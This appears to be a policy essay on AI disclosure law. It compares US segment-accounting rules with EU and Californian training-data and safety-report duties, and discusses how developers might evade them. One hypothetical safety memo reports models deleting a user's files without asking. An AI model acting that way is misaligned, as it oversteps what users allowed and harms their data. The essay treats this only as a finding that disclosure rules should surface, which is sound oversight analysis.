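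Christine Botosan, a member of FASB, raised the same objection when she dissented from the board's 2023 amendment to the standard, which required companies to disclose significant expenses. She warned that some companies might get the disclosure they want by tailoring the reports they give the decision maker.

Cheng and Wang checked how often American companies with several segments disclosed 17 items that the standard lists, such as assets, depreciation and capital spending, from 2000 to 2020. Companies disclosed a given item only about half the time. They omitted total assets 20.5% of the time, capital spending 30.7%, and income tax about 87%.

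A company can omit most of these items without breaking the rule if the decision maker doesn't receive them. The count also treats six versions of profit as separate items, though a company need publish only one, so a company that published one version and every other item would score only 12 out of 17. Cheng and Wang say that counting the six as one makes no material difference to their results, but "about half" is still a poor estimate of how often companies break the rule.

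Cheng and Wang also found that share prices were slow to react to industry news at the companies that omitted the most items. That would be surprising if managers truly ignored those items, because investors should then hardly need them. A trader who exploited the delay would have earned about 1% a month. There was no such delay at companies with able managers, those with strong oversight, or those with little to fear from competitors. A rule that relies on internal reports therefore seems to work worst at the companies a regulator would worry about most. However, Cheng and Wang had to infer this from published notes because they could not see the reports that chief executives received.

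Under IFRS 8, the international counterpart of SFAS 131, the European companies studied by Leung and Verriest disclosed regions they had previously merged. But studies by André, Filip and Moldovan and by Bugeja, Czernkowski and Moran, which Cheng and Wang cite, found that companies in Europe and Australia disclosed less about each segment's assets, capital spending and research. Drafters of an AI rule should expect the same trade-off. If the law specifies the units but lets the developer choose which figures to report, the developer can publish more units and say less about each.

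### A second division for everyone

FASB knew that a company's own structure might leave out what readers most wanted to compare. So SFAS 131 also requires every company, even one with a single segment, to report a few facts that don't depend on how managers organise it. The company must give its sales by product or service, or by groups of similar ones, unless that is impracticable. It must also give sales and long-lived assets by country, and disclose when a single customer provides a tenth or more of its revenue. These figures come from the main accounts, so managers cannot substitute an internal measure.

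This backstop limits the damage when a company merges too many divisions into one segment. If a third of its sales come from abroad, a company that claims one segment still has to show that. But it doesn't have to show whether it makes any money there, because FASB dropped the old requirement to publish earnings by region.

Hope and Thomas asked three people who had sat on the American and Canadian boards why companies no longer had to publish earnings by region. They said it was a concession to companies, which had complained that the new detail on lines of business was already too much. About 74% of the 502 multinationals in the study then stopped publishing earnings by region. Over the next five years, their foreign sales grew by 29%, against 14% for the companies that kept publishing. Their foreign profit margin stayed around 6%, while the margin of those that kept publishing rose from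 6.7% to 9.1%.

Hope and Thomas found few signs that weak companies had chosen to stop disclosing, which could also have explained the results. The two groups had similar margins at home in most years afterwards, and analysts made similar forecasts for them just before the change. Companies might still have known something that analysts did not. Either way, the companies kept the unit, a country, and gave up only the figure that would have shown failure. A drafter who trades away items from a fixed list should keep the ones that can come out badly.

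### Four possible units for an AI rule

A drafter has at least four candidates for the basic unit in AI. One is the *checkpoint*, a copy of a model that the developer saves during training.

| Basic unit | What one entry covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model as marketed | Everything on sale under one name | The developer chooses the name and can put later versions under it |
| Internal checkpoint | One saved copy of a model | Training produces many copies that no customer ever uses |
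| Deployed system | A model with the filters, instructions and tools that customers get | Settings change often, and a filter can hide a weakness in the model beneath it |
| Release documents | Whatever the people who approved the release saw separately | The developer writes the documents and can leave things out |

The marketed name has the same defect as the industry category in SFAS 14. It looks like a fixed category, but the company decides how much it covers. OpenAI's single European summary for every release of GPT-6 Astra may be accurate, but a reader can't tell that from the name.

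Checkpoints are exact, but there are far too many of them to serve as the basic unit. They are more useful as identifiers. If a developer states which checkpoint it tested and which one it sells, a reader can see whether they are the same.

The deployed system is the unit closest to what can hurt someone, and California's duty already applies to systems and services. It works poorly as the only unit, because one model may serve both a consumer chatbot with strict filters and a business customer with hardly any. Readers could infer little about the business customer's system from a good result for the chatbot.

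Release documents, which the person who approves a model's release usually reads first, are the nearest equivalent of the operating segment. If that person saw separate results for hacking and for weapons, the developer clearly thought the difference worth knowing. Tying disclosure to these documents adds little work, because they already exist.

In one respect this would be easier to enforce than the accounting rule. A chief executive reviews segments all year, and outsiders can't tell when, but a release has a public date. A developer that says nobody looked at separate results before a particular launch is therefore making a specific and embarrassing claim.

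The release documents will help much less with training data, because the people who approve a launch want to know whether the model is safe and good enough, and have little reason to ask which archives its text came from. The list of datasets and licences that engineers and lawyers keep is a better internal source. Where a developer keeps no such list, disclosure has to rely on the rule's fixed categories.

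### A combined rule and how to evade it

A drafter could combine the two approaches as SFAS 131 does. For every version that outsiders can use, the developer would publish a separate result for each unit that appeared separately in the release documents. It would also publish a fixed list, whether or not anyone inside had looked at the figures that way. The list could be as short as this:

- the identity of each version on sale and of the checkpoint that the developer tested;
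- the result for each danger that the law names;
- the amount of training data from each broad kind of source.

Suppose a developer is about to release a large model and a cheaper small one. The large model refuses 98% of dangerous requests about weapons and 62% of those about hacking. The small one refuses 94% and 46%. With equal numbers of requests, the family's average is 75%, and the developer would like to publish that figure. Its safety team has sent the release committee a memo with all four results and a fifth finding, that the models deleted a user's files without asking in one task out of 50. Under the combined rule, the developer publishes all five.

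For the next release, the developer tells the safety team to put only the 75% in the memo, which is the tailoring that Botosan warned about. If the law names weapons and hacking, the fixed list still forces the developer to disclose the four refusal rates, but the deleted files go unreported because no legislator had thought of them. The rule's fixed list therefore covers dangers that the drafter foresaw, and its use of internal documents covers those that only the developer has noticed, which are the easiest to leave out.

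A developer could also evade the rule by choosing a decision maker who receives little information. Page received weekly summaries while Pichai had the detail, and a developer could likewise let its chief executive approve a launch from a one-page summary while the head of safety reads a 200-page report. The rule should cover everything received by anyone who approved the release, recommended it or had the power to stop it. It should also require the developer to publish these people's positions. Deloitte's *Operating Results Are Regularly Reviewed* explains that FASB now requires companies to disclose the decision maker's title, partly because investors said this would help them ask managers better questions.

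A developer might also stop putting information in writing. Under the segment rule, according to the accounting firm PwC, a decision maker may receive information on paper, electronically or in regularly scheduled meetings. An AI rule should likewise count slides, dashboards and spoken briefings. It should omit the word "regularly", which suits a company's monthly reports but would let a developer argue that a single briefing before a launch does not count. Because spoken briefings leave no written record, the rule also needs to require one for each release decision.

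Dashboards make it hard to determine which results a decision maker has received. PwC warns companies that better information systems may easily give the decision maker more detail and so trigger more disclosure. If an AI developer's chief executive can open any test result with two clicks, a rule that treats her as having received them all could require the developer to disclose thousands of figures and would give it a reason to block her access. But excluding everything on the dashboard would encourage the developer to put every awkward result there and none in the memo. A workable compromise is to count what someone sent to the decision makers, presented to them or relied on in a recommendation, plus anything they actually opened.

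The developer could also avoid making a new decision by approving a family of models once, on good results, and then shipping weaker or riskier versions as updates. If the version on sale differs from the checkpoint that the committee approved, the developer should have to say so and either publish results for the new version or explain why the old results still apply. A developer that may decide for itself which updates need a new report, as in New York, could set the threshold so high that few updates need one.

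None of these repairs removes the worst side effect, which is that a developer may give its release committee less detail because a rule would make that detail public. A company that cuts detail from its internal segment reports risks running its businesses a little worse, but an AI developer may release a model that a better-informed committee would have stopped. The accounting studies can't show how common such cuts are, since researchers rarely see internal reports.

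The drafter can reduce the damage by requiring the developer to show the fixed list to the release committee as well as the public. The committee would then always see the 46%, and the developer would gain nothing by leaving it out of the memo. Reporting of dangers not on the list would still depend on what the safety team felt free to write, so the regulator needs the power to add dangers to the list without a new act.

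## Decide when several models may share one report

A developer may sell a dozen slightly different versions of one model, and a dozen copies of the same report would help nobody, so a disclosure rule has to let some models share one. American accounting rules let a company combine operating segments that are similar. The EU lets a developer cover several models with one training-data summary if their separate summaries would be identical. In practice, the EU test is easier to satisfy, even though "identical" sounds much stricter than "similar".

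### The accounting test, step by step

ASC 280 lets a company combine two operating segments only if they pass three tests. Deloitte's *Step 1* explains these tests alongside the text of the standard.

A company may combine segments only if doing so is consistent with the purpose of the standard, which is to help readers understand the company's different activities and the economic conditions each one faces. Deloitte gives the example of a burger chain that serves the same menu in the United States and Europe but expects slower growth in Europe because the economy there is weak. Combining the two segments may fail this test.

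The segments must also have similar economic characteristics. For example, their *gross margins*, the share of sales left after the direct cost of the goods, should be similar on average over the long term. The standard uses gross margin because the way managers allocate shared costs is less likely to affect it. The idea is that the segments should have essentially the same future prospects.

Finally, the segments must be similar in each of these respects:

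- their products and services;
- how the company produces them;
- the type of customer;
- how the company distributes them;
- the regulation they face, where it matters, as in banking or insurance.

Segments that are similar in only four of the five respects can't be combined. FASB rejected a proposal to require similarity in only a majority of them, because it expected readers to lose valuable information. Deloitte describes a retailer that sells luxury handbags only in its own shops and budget handbags both there and through department stores. The retailer would most likely have to report the two kinds of handbag separately, because department stores are a different class of customer.

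The test still leaves a lot to judgment. The standard doesn't define "similar" and sets no limit on the gap between two margins. Whether products count as similar also depends on what else the company sells. FASB explained that a company with a road construction business might treat all its consumer products as similar, while a company that sells only consumer products might think razor blades quite different from toasters. This room for judgment probably matters, given what Bens and colleagues found about it.

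### Two segments with margins of 30% and 12%

Suppose a paint company has a North American segment with a gross margin of 30% and a European segment with a gross margin of 12%. Each has sales of 100, and the two are alike in all five respects. If the company combines them, it reports a gross profit of 42 on sales of 200, a 21% margin that neither segment earns. The next year, European sales double and both segments' margins stay the same. The combined margin falls to 18% (54 on sales of 300), and a reader may conclude that the company cut its prices.

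Whether the company may combine them depends on how the gap arose and how long it will last. If Europe has earned about 12% for five years and the company expects no change, the segments fail the economic test and the company must keep them apart. A forecast that Europe will someday reach 30% doesn't help much, because a company cannot rely on projections while ignoring a history of different results.

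If Europe usually earns 30% and a supplier's failure cut its margin this year, the company has a better case for combining the segments. The standard's example allows companies to combine segments after a temporary supply problem, but the margins in that example differ only slightly, so a gap of 18 points would need strong evidence. The company could also have a case if it bought the European business last year and expects to close the gap soon by cutting duplicate costs. Deloitte thinks the company may combine the segments if the forecast is reasonable and achievable in the short term, and that it should keep checking whether the savings arrive.

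SEC staff can check a company's reasons for combining operating segments because they ask for the separate figures. They routinely ask whether a company has combined segments and, if so, for the analysis that justified it. They typically want revenue and profit for each operating segment over the past three to five years and the current period, and Deloitte believes they may also ask for several years of projections. Staff are likely to challenge a company that combines everything into one segment, or whose decision maker receives more detailed profit figures than it publishes.

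They can also compare the segment note with what the company says elsewhere. Deloitte gives the example of a retailer whose president, in a letter to shareholders, stressed the differences between its clothing and home-goods shops. That retailer would probably have to report them separately. The paint company would have the same problem if its chief executive had told analysts that Europe needed a turnaround.

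### Why "identical" is a weak test when the answers are vague

Paragraph 30 of the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) allows several models or versions to share a summary if its content would be the same for each. The developer should clearly specify which models or versions the summary covers. If a later version builds on a model already on the market and its summary would differ, the developer need only describe the data used for the modification and link to the original summary.

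This standard looks demanding because a single different answer requires a second document. But the rule compares answers on the form, whereas the accounting test compares the businesses themselves. Many of the answers are so broad that developers would give the same ones for very different models. For the amount of text used in training, the form offers three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. A developer would tick the same box for a model trained on 11 trillion tokens as for one trained on 50 trillion.

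Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, collected the published summaries and found this happening. SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), is in the same top band for text as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For sources such as licensed data, the form has only yes-or-no boxes, so a developer ticks "yes" whether the source supplied nearly all of the training data or almost none.

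OpenAI's filings show which kinds of questions get different answers for different models. The table compares OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra with its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026).

| Entry on the form | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date on the EU market | 11 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
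| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | Same | Same |
| Video | 10,000 to 1 million hours | More than 1 million hours | More than 1 million hours |
| Period of web crawling | About 2018 to August 2025 | About 2018 to December 2025 | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| OpenAI models named as writing synthetic data | GPT-5, o-series, GPT-4 family | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 |
| Most relevant web domains | Kinds of site only | Same wording | Same wording |

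Nearly everything else is the same, word for word. The answers differ where the form requires a date, a name or a number rather than a description. A reader can ask why the crawling for Astra starts in 2013, before OpenAI existed, but has nothing to ask about the description of web domains, because OpenAI used the same sentence for three models it released over nine months.

A drafter could make "identical" stricter by requiring precise figures. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) already do this elsewhere, stating that a developer notifying the Commission of a very powerful model should give the amount of computation used in training to two significant figures. But if every summary had to give token counts that precisely, almost no two versions could share one, even if they differed only by a small correction. The rule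 would therefore need a tolerance, which would make the test "similar", the word accountants use, rather than "identical".

The provision for later versions has a related problem. Suppose the original summary lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and three later documents each list an addition of between 1 billion and 10 trillion. The reader cannot tell from these ranges whether the additions were negligible or more than doubled the data. The developer should have to publish the new total as well as the addition.

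### How developers group their models

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin finds and grades the summaries, and it has the fullest record of what each developer files. In August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that Google filed one summary per model family, such as "Gemini Pro", even where the models and their training differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often differed in important ways.

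By 2 December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, which still varied widely in how much each one covered. Mistral had one for each of the three sizes of its Ministral 3 model. Anthropic mostly had one per model but covered Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 together. Nvidia had a single summary for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family, and Midjourney had one for all its image and video models.

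AIAL also listed 46 models that it thought needed a summary but appeared to lack one, and 14 of them were Google's. Google may believe that its family documents cover some of these. If so, AIAL's count is too high, but an outsider can't correct it without knowing which models Google puts in each family. A shared report therefore makes it hard to tell even whether a developer has failed to file.

OpenAI's wording is broader than a family name. In all three summaries in the table, it applied its account of the types and quantities of data to the named model and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". OpenAI named none of these later releases, and the phrase includes ones that did not yet exist. It could at least have named those already out, since it dated the GPT-5.2 summary 30 July 2026, more than seven months after that model went on sale.

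### The case of GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 as three models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a capable lower-cost model and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. In August AIAL found a training-data summary for Luna but none for Sol. Its *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) notes that Terra had none either.

AIAL suggested an innocent explanation. If Luna were the base model for Sol, OpenAI would not need a second summary unless Sol was different enough to count as a separate model. But building the flagship from the smallest model in the family would be odd. According to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Luna*, Luna roughly corresponds to the "nano" models of earlier families.

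It seems more likely that OpenAI made Sol by training GPT-5.5 further. The clause about subsequent releases would then cover Sol, while Luna, which had its own training run, would need its own document. An earlier filing fits this pattern, since AIAL found a summary for GPT-5.4 Nano but none for the full-size GPT-5.4. This is a guess, and OpenAI's summary for Astra is some evidence against it, because it lists GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 separately among the models that wrote synthetic data, as if they were different models.

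OpenAI might instead have wanted to hide something about its flagship, but its published summaries are so alike that one for Sol would probably have revealed almost nothing.

On 2 December, nearly five months after the release, AIAL still listed the summaries for Sol and Terra as missing. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 may cover Sol, but outsiders cannot tell. In its notice, the Commission asks developers to indicate clearly which models a summary covers, and OpenAI could have done this with a one-line list of names.

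### A similarity test for models

A drafter can adapt the accounting test to AI by comparing the models themselves. The table gives a version that would work for both safety reports and training data.

| What accountants compare | What a regulator could compare |
|---|---|
| Long-term profit margins | Results on each danger that the law names |
| Products | What the models can do, such as writing text or operating a computer |
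| Production processes | The main training run, and the data added after it |
| Customers | Whether the public, businesses or only approved testers can use them |
| Distribution | Whether the developer runs the model itself or lets people download it |
| Regulation | Whether both are powerful enough for stricter legal duties |

In the earlier example, the large model and its cheaper version might pass as similar on refusal rates for weapons (98% and 94%). But their refusal rates for hacking (62% and 46%) are 16 points apart, so they would need separate safety reports even though they share a name. They could still share a training-data summary if the developer had trained both on the same data.

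A numerical limit would be easier to enforce than "similar", and it suits test results better than profits because the developer can run the same questions on both models. A rule might allow their scores to differ by up to five points on each named danger. It would also need to set a minimum number of questions, since a score based on only 100 can easily move five points by chance.

Developers should have to report on each model separately unless they show that the models qualify to share a report. The developer would keep a short analysis comparing each model's results and give it to the regulator on request, as companies do with SEC staff. The public report should state that the developer has combined models, as ASC 280 requires for segments.

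### When an updated model counts as new

If a developer improves a model every few weeks, a report that was accurate at release can be badly out of date a year later. The law has to specify when an update is big enough to need a new report.

The EU changed its answer during drafting. Its measure is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The draft in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) would have treated a developer's modification of its own model as a distinct model if the modification used more than about 3 × 10²¹ operations. That is 0.03% of the compute for a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train, so a great many updates to the largest models would have needed a separate summary.

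The final guidelines dropped this threshold. A model's life now begins with its large pre-training run, the main run that gives it its general abilities, and anything the original developer does to it afterwards counts as the same model. The law firm Orrick summarised the result as "never a new model" in *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explained that developers merge, compress and distil models (train one on another's answers), which makes it hard to draw a line between them. One advantage of the broad definition is that the duty to keep technical documentation up to date continues throughout the model's life.

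A compute threshold remains only for companies that modify another company's model. If the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, the company becomes responsible for the result as a new model, but it has to summarise only the data it added. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a high threshold that most fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) will not reach. If an outside company adds 40% to a model's training compute, it has to publish a summary as the provider of a new model. If the original developer does the same, the model still counts as the old one, and the developer must revise the existing summary only if the new data changes the answers.

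The broad definition may also delay some filings. Developers have until August 2027 to file for models that were on sale before 2 August 2025, and Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that they might present a new "4.5" as an incremental update to stay within this grace period. Under the final guidelines, a developer could make that argument for a version released in 2026 if it came from the same pre-training run as one of those older models.

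California's SB 53, like New York's act, requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model and leaves large developers to define that term in their own safety frameworks. Their definitions can cover changes that use little compute but matter a great deal, such as a short round of training that makes a model more willing to help with hacking.

### How small updates add up

Suppose a framework defines a substantial modification as one that changes any safety score by at least five points from the previous version. A model refuses 62% of hacking requests at launch, then 58%, 54%, 50% and 46% after four successive updates. Each update changes the score by four points, so the developer never publishes a new report, although the refusal rate is now 16 points below the published one.

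The same thing can happen with training data. A developer could launch a model trained on 11 trillion tokens and then add 2 trillion in each of five updates. Nearly half of the 21 trillion tokens would have been added after the developer wrote its summary, but the text band would still be "more than 10 trillion". If the other answers hadn't changed either, the Commission's notice wouldn't require a revision, because developers must update the summary only when new data changes what it should contain.

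A drafter could require *cumulative counting*, which means comparing each version with the last one that had its own report. In the refusal example, the second update is 8 points below the launch version and triggers a report. The fourth is 8 points below the second and triggers another. SB 53 is a good legal precedent because it counts later fine-tuning towards the amount of compute that makes a model a frontier model. The EU is another, since it also uses cumulative compute to identify the most powerful models. Cumulative counting still depends on what the developer measures, so a developer that doesn't rerun the hacking test after an update will not find that the score has fallen.

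A fixed renewal date would catch changes that a developer failed to measure or preferred to ignore. Companies publish a segment note every year whether or not anything has changed, so nobody has to decide whether the changes were substantial. A year would be far too long for AI, since OpenAI put GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on sale within nine months. The EU's six-month interval is better, but it should apply even when the developer believes its answers have not changed. The developer would then have to check them and make a new statement for which the regulator could hold it responsible.

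The easiest fix is for each report to list every model and version it covers. Unlisted models would not be covered, so a phrase such as "all subsequent releases" would have no effect. OpenAI would have had to add Sol to an existing summary or publish a new one, and either choice would have told readers something about how it made the model. Outsiders could also see which models the developer claims are alike and test that claim, though the list itself wouldn't show that the claim is true.

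The list needs identifiers that change whenever the model does. OpenAI's developer page gives Luna's default version as "gpt-5.6-luna", with no date. In August, OpenAI published a separate document on updates to Sol and Luna. If the updated Luna kept the same identifier, a list using it would not distinguish the July model from the August one. A drafter should require a dated identifier for every version customers can use.

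These fixes work best together, because outsiders can see from the list which versions exist, cumulative counting catches large changes quickly, and the renewal date limits how long anything else can go unreported. The main burden falls on developers that release many versions. The drafter can keep it low by letting them add a version to the list without rewriting the report, provided they have run the similarity test and kept the results. The rules must also cover changes made outside the model. Removing a filter that blocks hacking requests, for example, uses no training compute and leaves the model unchanged, so a rule that counts only compute or new versions would miss it.

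## Set the size above which an item must be named

Even a report on the right model can reveal little about what is in it, because disclosure rules let the developer leave small items unnamed. Some cut-off is necessary, since a list of every dataset and website would be too long to read. Accountants combine two kinds of cut-off. The EU uses several for training data, and California uses none.

### The 10% tests and the 75% floor

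Deloitte's *3.3 Step 2* reproduces the size tests in ASC 280. A company must report an operating segment separately if it passes any one of them:

- its revenue, including sales to the company's other segments, is at least 10% of all segments' combined revenue;
- its profit or loss is at least 10% of the profitable segments' combined profit or the loss-making segments' combined loss, whichever is larger;
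- its assets are at least 10% of all segments' combined assets.

The profit test does not use net profit because net profit can be close to zero. If some segments earn 100 and others lose 98, a tenth of net profit is only 0.2, and almost any segment would exceed that threshold.

Suppose a home-improvement company has six segments that sell only to outside customers. The thresholds are 100 for sales, 11 for profit or loss (a tenth of the profitable segments' combined profit of 110) and 80 for assets.

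| Segment | Sales | Profit or loss | Assets | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 380 | 60 | 300 | All three |
| Paint | 260 | 35 | 220 | All three |
| Lighting | 90 | −30 | 75 | Profit or loss |
| Garden | 85 | 9 | 70 | None |
| Locks | 95 | −8 | 65 | None |
| Flooring | 90 | 6 | 70 | None |
| Total | 1,000 | 72 | 800 | |

Lighting is too small to pass on sales or assets, and the company has to name it only because it loses so much.

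The three named segments bring in 730 of the 1,000, or 73%. Under the 75% of consolidated revenue test (EY, 2026), the segments a company names must together account for at least 75% of its consolidated revenue, which counts only sales to outsiders. The company must therefore name one more segment, even though none of the other three passed a 10% test.

The standard doesn't specify which segment to add. Locks is the largest one left, but a manager who doesn't want to discuss its loss can name Garden instead, which takes the total to 81.5%. Locks and Flooring then go into "all other", which shows a loss of 2 on sales of 185. If the standard required companies to add segments from largest to smallest, this company would have to name Locks.

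The floor matters most when a company consists of many small parts. If a company has eleven segments with equal sales, profits and assets, each has 9.1% of the total and none reaches 10%. The floor still requires the company to name nine of them. Without it, the company could put its whole business into "all other".

The floor also catches a company whose named segments sell mostly to each other. In one of Deloitte's examples, a sports ball maker has a leather plant that sells about 90% of its output to the company's other divisions. The plant passes the 10% revenue test, but only its small outside sales count towards the 75%.

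The asset test is easier to avoid. According to Deloitte, a company can skip it if its decision maker does not review assets by segment, and Alphabet told the SEC that its decision maker does not review them that way.

### The EU's 3% rule for public datasets

The European Commission's template has a similar test for public datasets, meaning collections that a third party compiled and anyone can download free. A developer must name a public dataset if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of one kind, such as text or images, that the developer used in training. The developer need only describe the other public datasets in general terms.

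Since each named dataset must exceed 3%, there can be at most 33 of them for each kind of data. There is no minimum number, because the template has no equivalent of the 75% floor. A developer that used 40 text datasets of 2.5% each would not have to name any of them.

A reader can use this arithmetic to check a filing. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ticked text, images, audio and video as kinds of public data it used, but named only text from Common Crawl. If that list is complete, no public image dataset held more than 3% of the public images, so OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them. The same is true for audio and for video. This is possible, but OpenAI wrote only that the training data "includes" Common Crawl text, so it may have left out other large datasets. A regulator could check by asking how many public image datasets OpenAI used.

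Because the threshold is a percentage, a dataset can fall below it when the developer adds other data. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text, including a collection of books with 400 billion tokens, which is about four million books at roughly 100,000 tokens each. The books are 4% of the total, so the developer must name them. If it adds 4 trillion tokens from other public datasets, the books are 2.9% of 14 trillion and the developer no longer has to name them.

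Few developers would do this on purpose. The Commission counts data after filtering, so a developer cannot pad the total with text it discards before training. It would have to train on the extra 4 trillion tokens, which would cost money and could make the model worse.

A rule that sets its threshold only as a percentage becomes weaker each year as training sets grow, even if no one tries to evade it. Under a 3% threshold, a developer that trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text must name only datasets larger than 300 billion tokens. With 50 trillion, it must name only those larger than 1.5 trillion, the equivalent of 15 million books.

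Readers also need the total to check a percentage threshold. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, wrote in its filing for the small open model SmolLM3 that the training text came to 11 trillion tokens and that nearly all of it was public, so the threshold was about 330 billion tokens. It named eight large public datasets and linked to a full list of those it used in pre-training. OpenAI gave only a size range for all its text, public or not, so readers cannot work out the size above which it had to name a dataset.

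### What the rule against splitting leaves open

The Commission foresaw that a developer might cut a large dataset into pieces of less than 3% each. It tells developers to measure a dataset without splitting it, "to prevent reporting circumvention". It also defines a dataset as a single, pre-packaged collection and says that filtering part of a collection does not create a new dataset.

This stops the developer from splitting a dataset, but the publisher of the dataset may already have done so. Common Crawl releases its archive as snapshots that users can download separately. A developer whose public text consisted of 50 snapshots at 2% each could argue that each was its own pre-packaged collection and that it had no large dataset to name. The Commission could reasonably reply that the snapshots are parts of one dataset, because the template describes public datasets as downloadable "as a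 whole or in predefined chunks". But the template also gives snapshots of Common Crawl as an example of a public dataset, which could support the developer's argument.

In practice, OpenAI named Common Crawl as a whole, as did Anthropic in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. A 75% floor would make the argument pointless anyway, because the developer would still have to name 38 of the 50 snapshots.

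The clause also doesn't address the opposite choice, which is to use a name too broad to be informative. Several of the datasets Hugging Face listed for SmolLM3, such as FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, are filtered selections from Common Crawl. Each has a link, so a reader can download it and search for a particular website. If Hugging Face had listed only "text from Common Crawl", a reader couldn't tell which of the archive's billions of pages it had kept. The template does ask a developer that used only part of a dataset to describe how it chose that part, but a general description is enough. A drafter should require the developer to name the most specific public version it used, with its date.

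### The top 10% of web domains

For pages that a developer or its contractor collected, the Commission requires a list of web domains, such as example.com. The developer should rank the domains by how much content it scraped from each and list the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

To see how much such a list covers, suppose that a developer scraped a million domains and that the size of each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the second-largest is half the size of the largest and the third is a third of its size. The sum of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on is about 14.4 for all million domains, 12.1 for the first 100,000 and 7.5 for the first 1,000. A large developer would therefore name 100,000 domains with about 84% of the content, and a small one 1,000 domains with about 52%.

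Real web data can be much less concentrated. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* gives figures for FineWeb, a public dataset of text from 4 million domains. The table compares these figures with those expected under the 1/rank pattern for the same number of domains.

| Domains listed | Share of content under the 1/rank pattern | Measured share of FineWeb's pages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 5% |
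| 1,000 | 47% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 28% |

A small company that scraped data like FineWeb could satisfy the rule with a list that covered an eighth of the pages, while a large company would have to list 400,000 domains. Hugging Face doesn't give the share of pages those domains cover, but if the curve continues to flatten smoothly, it is between 60% and 95%.

These figures count pages, but the Commission ranks domains by the size of their content. In MassiveWeb, a collection Google DeepMind described in 2021, the top 20 domains held 15% of the data, more than the top 1,000 in FineWeb. A drafter who sets how many domains must be named therefore can't know in advance how much data they will cover.

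The Commission asks for the "top 10%" of domain names, ranked by size, which most naturally means a tenth of the names. A reader could mistake this for the domains that supply the top tenth of the content, which would be only two domains under the 1/rank pattern. The limit for small companies, 5% of domain names or 1,000 of them, makes sense only if the percentage refers to the number of names. A new rule should say explicitly that its percentage refers to the number of names.

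Unlike the 3% rule, this rule cannot be diluted by scraping more small sites, because that makes the list longer. Its weakness is that a developer can shorten the list by dropping small sites. If the developer drops the smallest half of its million domains, the list shrinks from 100,000 names to 50,000, but only about 5% of the content is lost under the 1/rank pattern. The developer may even have good reasons to drop them, since tiny sites often contain little of use.

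The larger problem is that a domain is often the wrong unit for the people who want to use the list. The Commission says its aim is to help rightsholders and others exercise their rights. A photographer who posts on a large image-sharing site will find the site on the list, but because it also holds millions of other people's work, she still won't know whether the developer used any of her photographs. A novelist with his own small site probably won't find it on the list. The template asks only for the top- and second-level domain name, so separate blogs on one hosting service may appear as a single entry.

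The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list. This recommendation would help the novelist because it has no size threshold, but it is voluntary. Few developers could call it difficult, since they already need to rank all the domains they scraped to find the top tenth. A drafter could make the service compulsory and let people search for individual accounts on large platforms. The list would then matter less. It does little at present, because some of the biggest developers describe kinds of site instead of naming domains.

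### When most models are in the top band

The template's three size bands are fixed amounts. Maynard counted the answers for text in July 2026 in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. Of 11 entries, six were in the top band (more than 10 trillion tokens), five in the middle band (1 billion to 10 trillion) and none in the lowest. Three of the middle five were versions of Microsoft's Phi, so counting by developer gives six in the top band and three in the middle.

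The top band includes Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, but also SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion parameters. Maynard's count does not include Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic also filed in the top band that month. SmolLM3 was trained on 11 trillion tokens, which puts it past the middle band. Hugging Face built its pre-training data from datasets last updated in February 2025 or earlier, at least five months before the Commission published the form.

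The middle band is no more useful, because its upper limit is 10,000 times its lower limit. Bria, which makes image models, ticked it and added "up to 19.2 billion tokens", a more informative figure than the band.

A drafter who wants to keep bands because exact totals might help competitors could make each band about three times as wide as the last, with no top band. The bands would run from 10 to 30 trillion tokens, 30 to 100, 100 to 300, and so on. A developer with 11 trillion tokens would no longer give the same answer as one with 50 trillion, and nobody would have to revise the form as models grow.

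### California's rule without a number

California's AB 2013 sets no size above which a dataset must be named. The final text, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a "high-level summary of the datasets", including their sources or owners and the number of data points, "which may be in general ranges".

In April 2024, the bill still required a description of each dataset, with its owner, its size and the dates when the developer first and last used it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024). The committee's staff accepted that no single description would give away a secret, but worried that competitors could combine the descriptions to infer exactly what data a developer had trained on. They proposed replacing "a description of each dataset" with "a high-level summary of the datasets". By June, the bill also allowed general ranges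 for the number of data points, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024).

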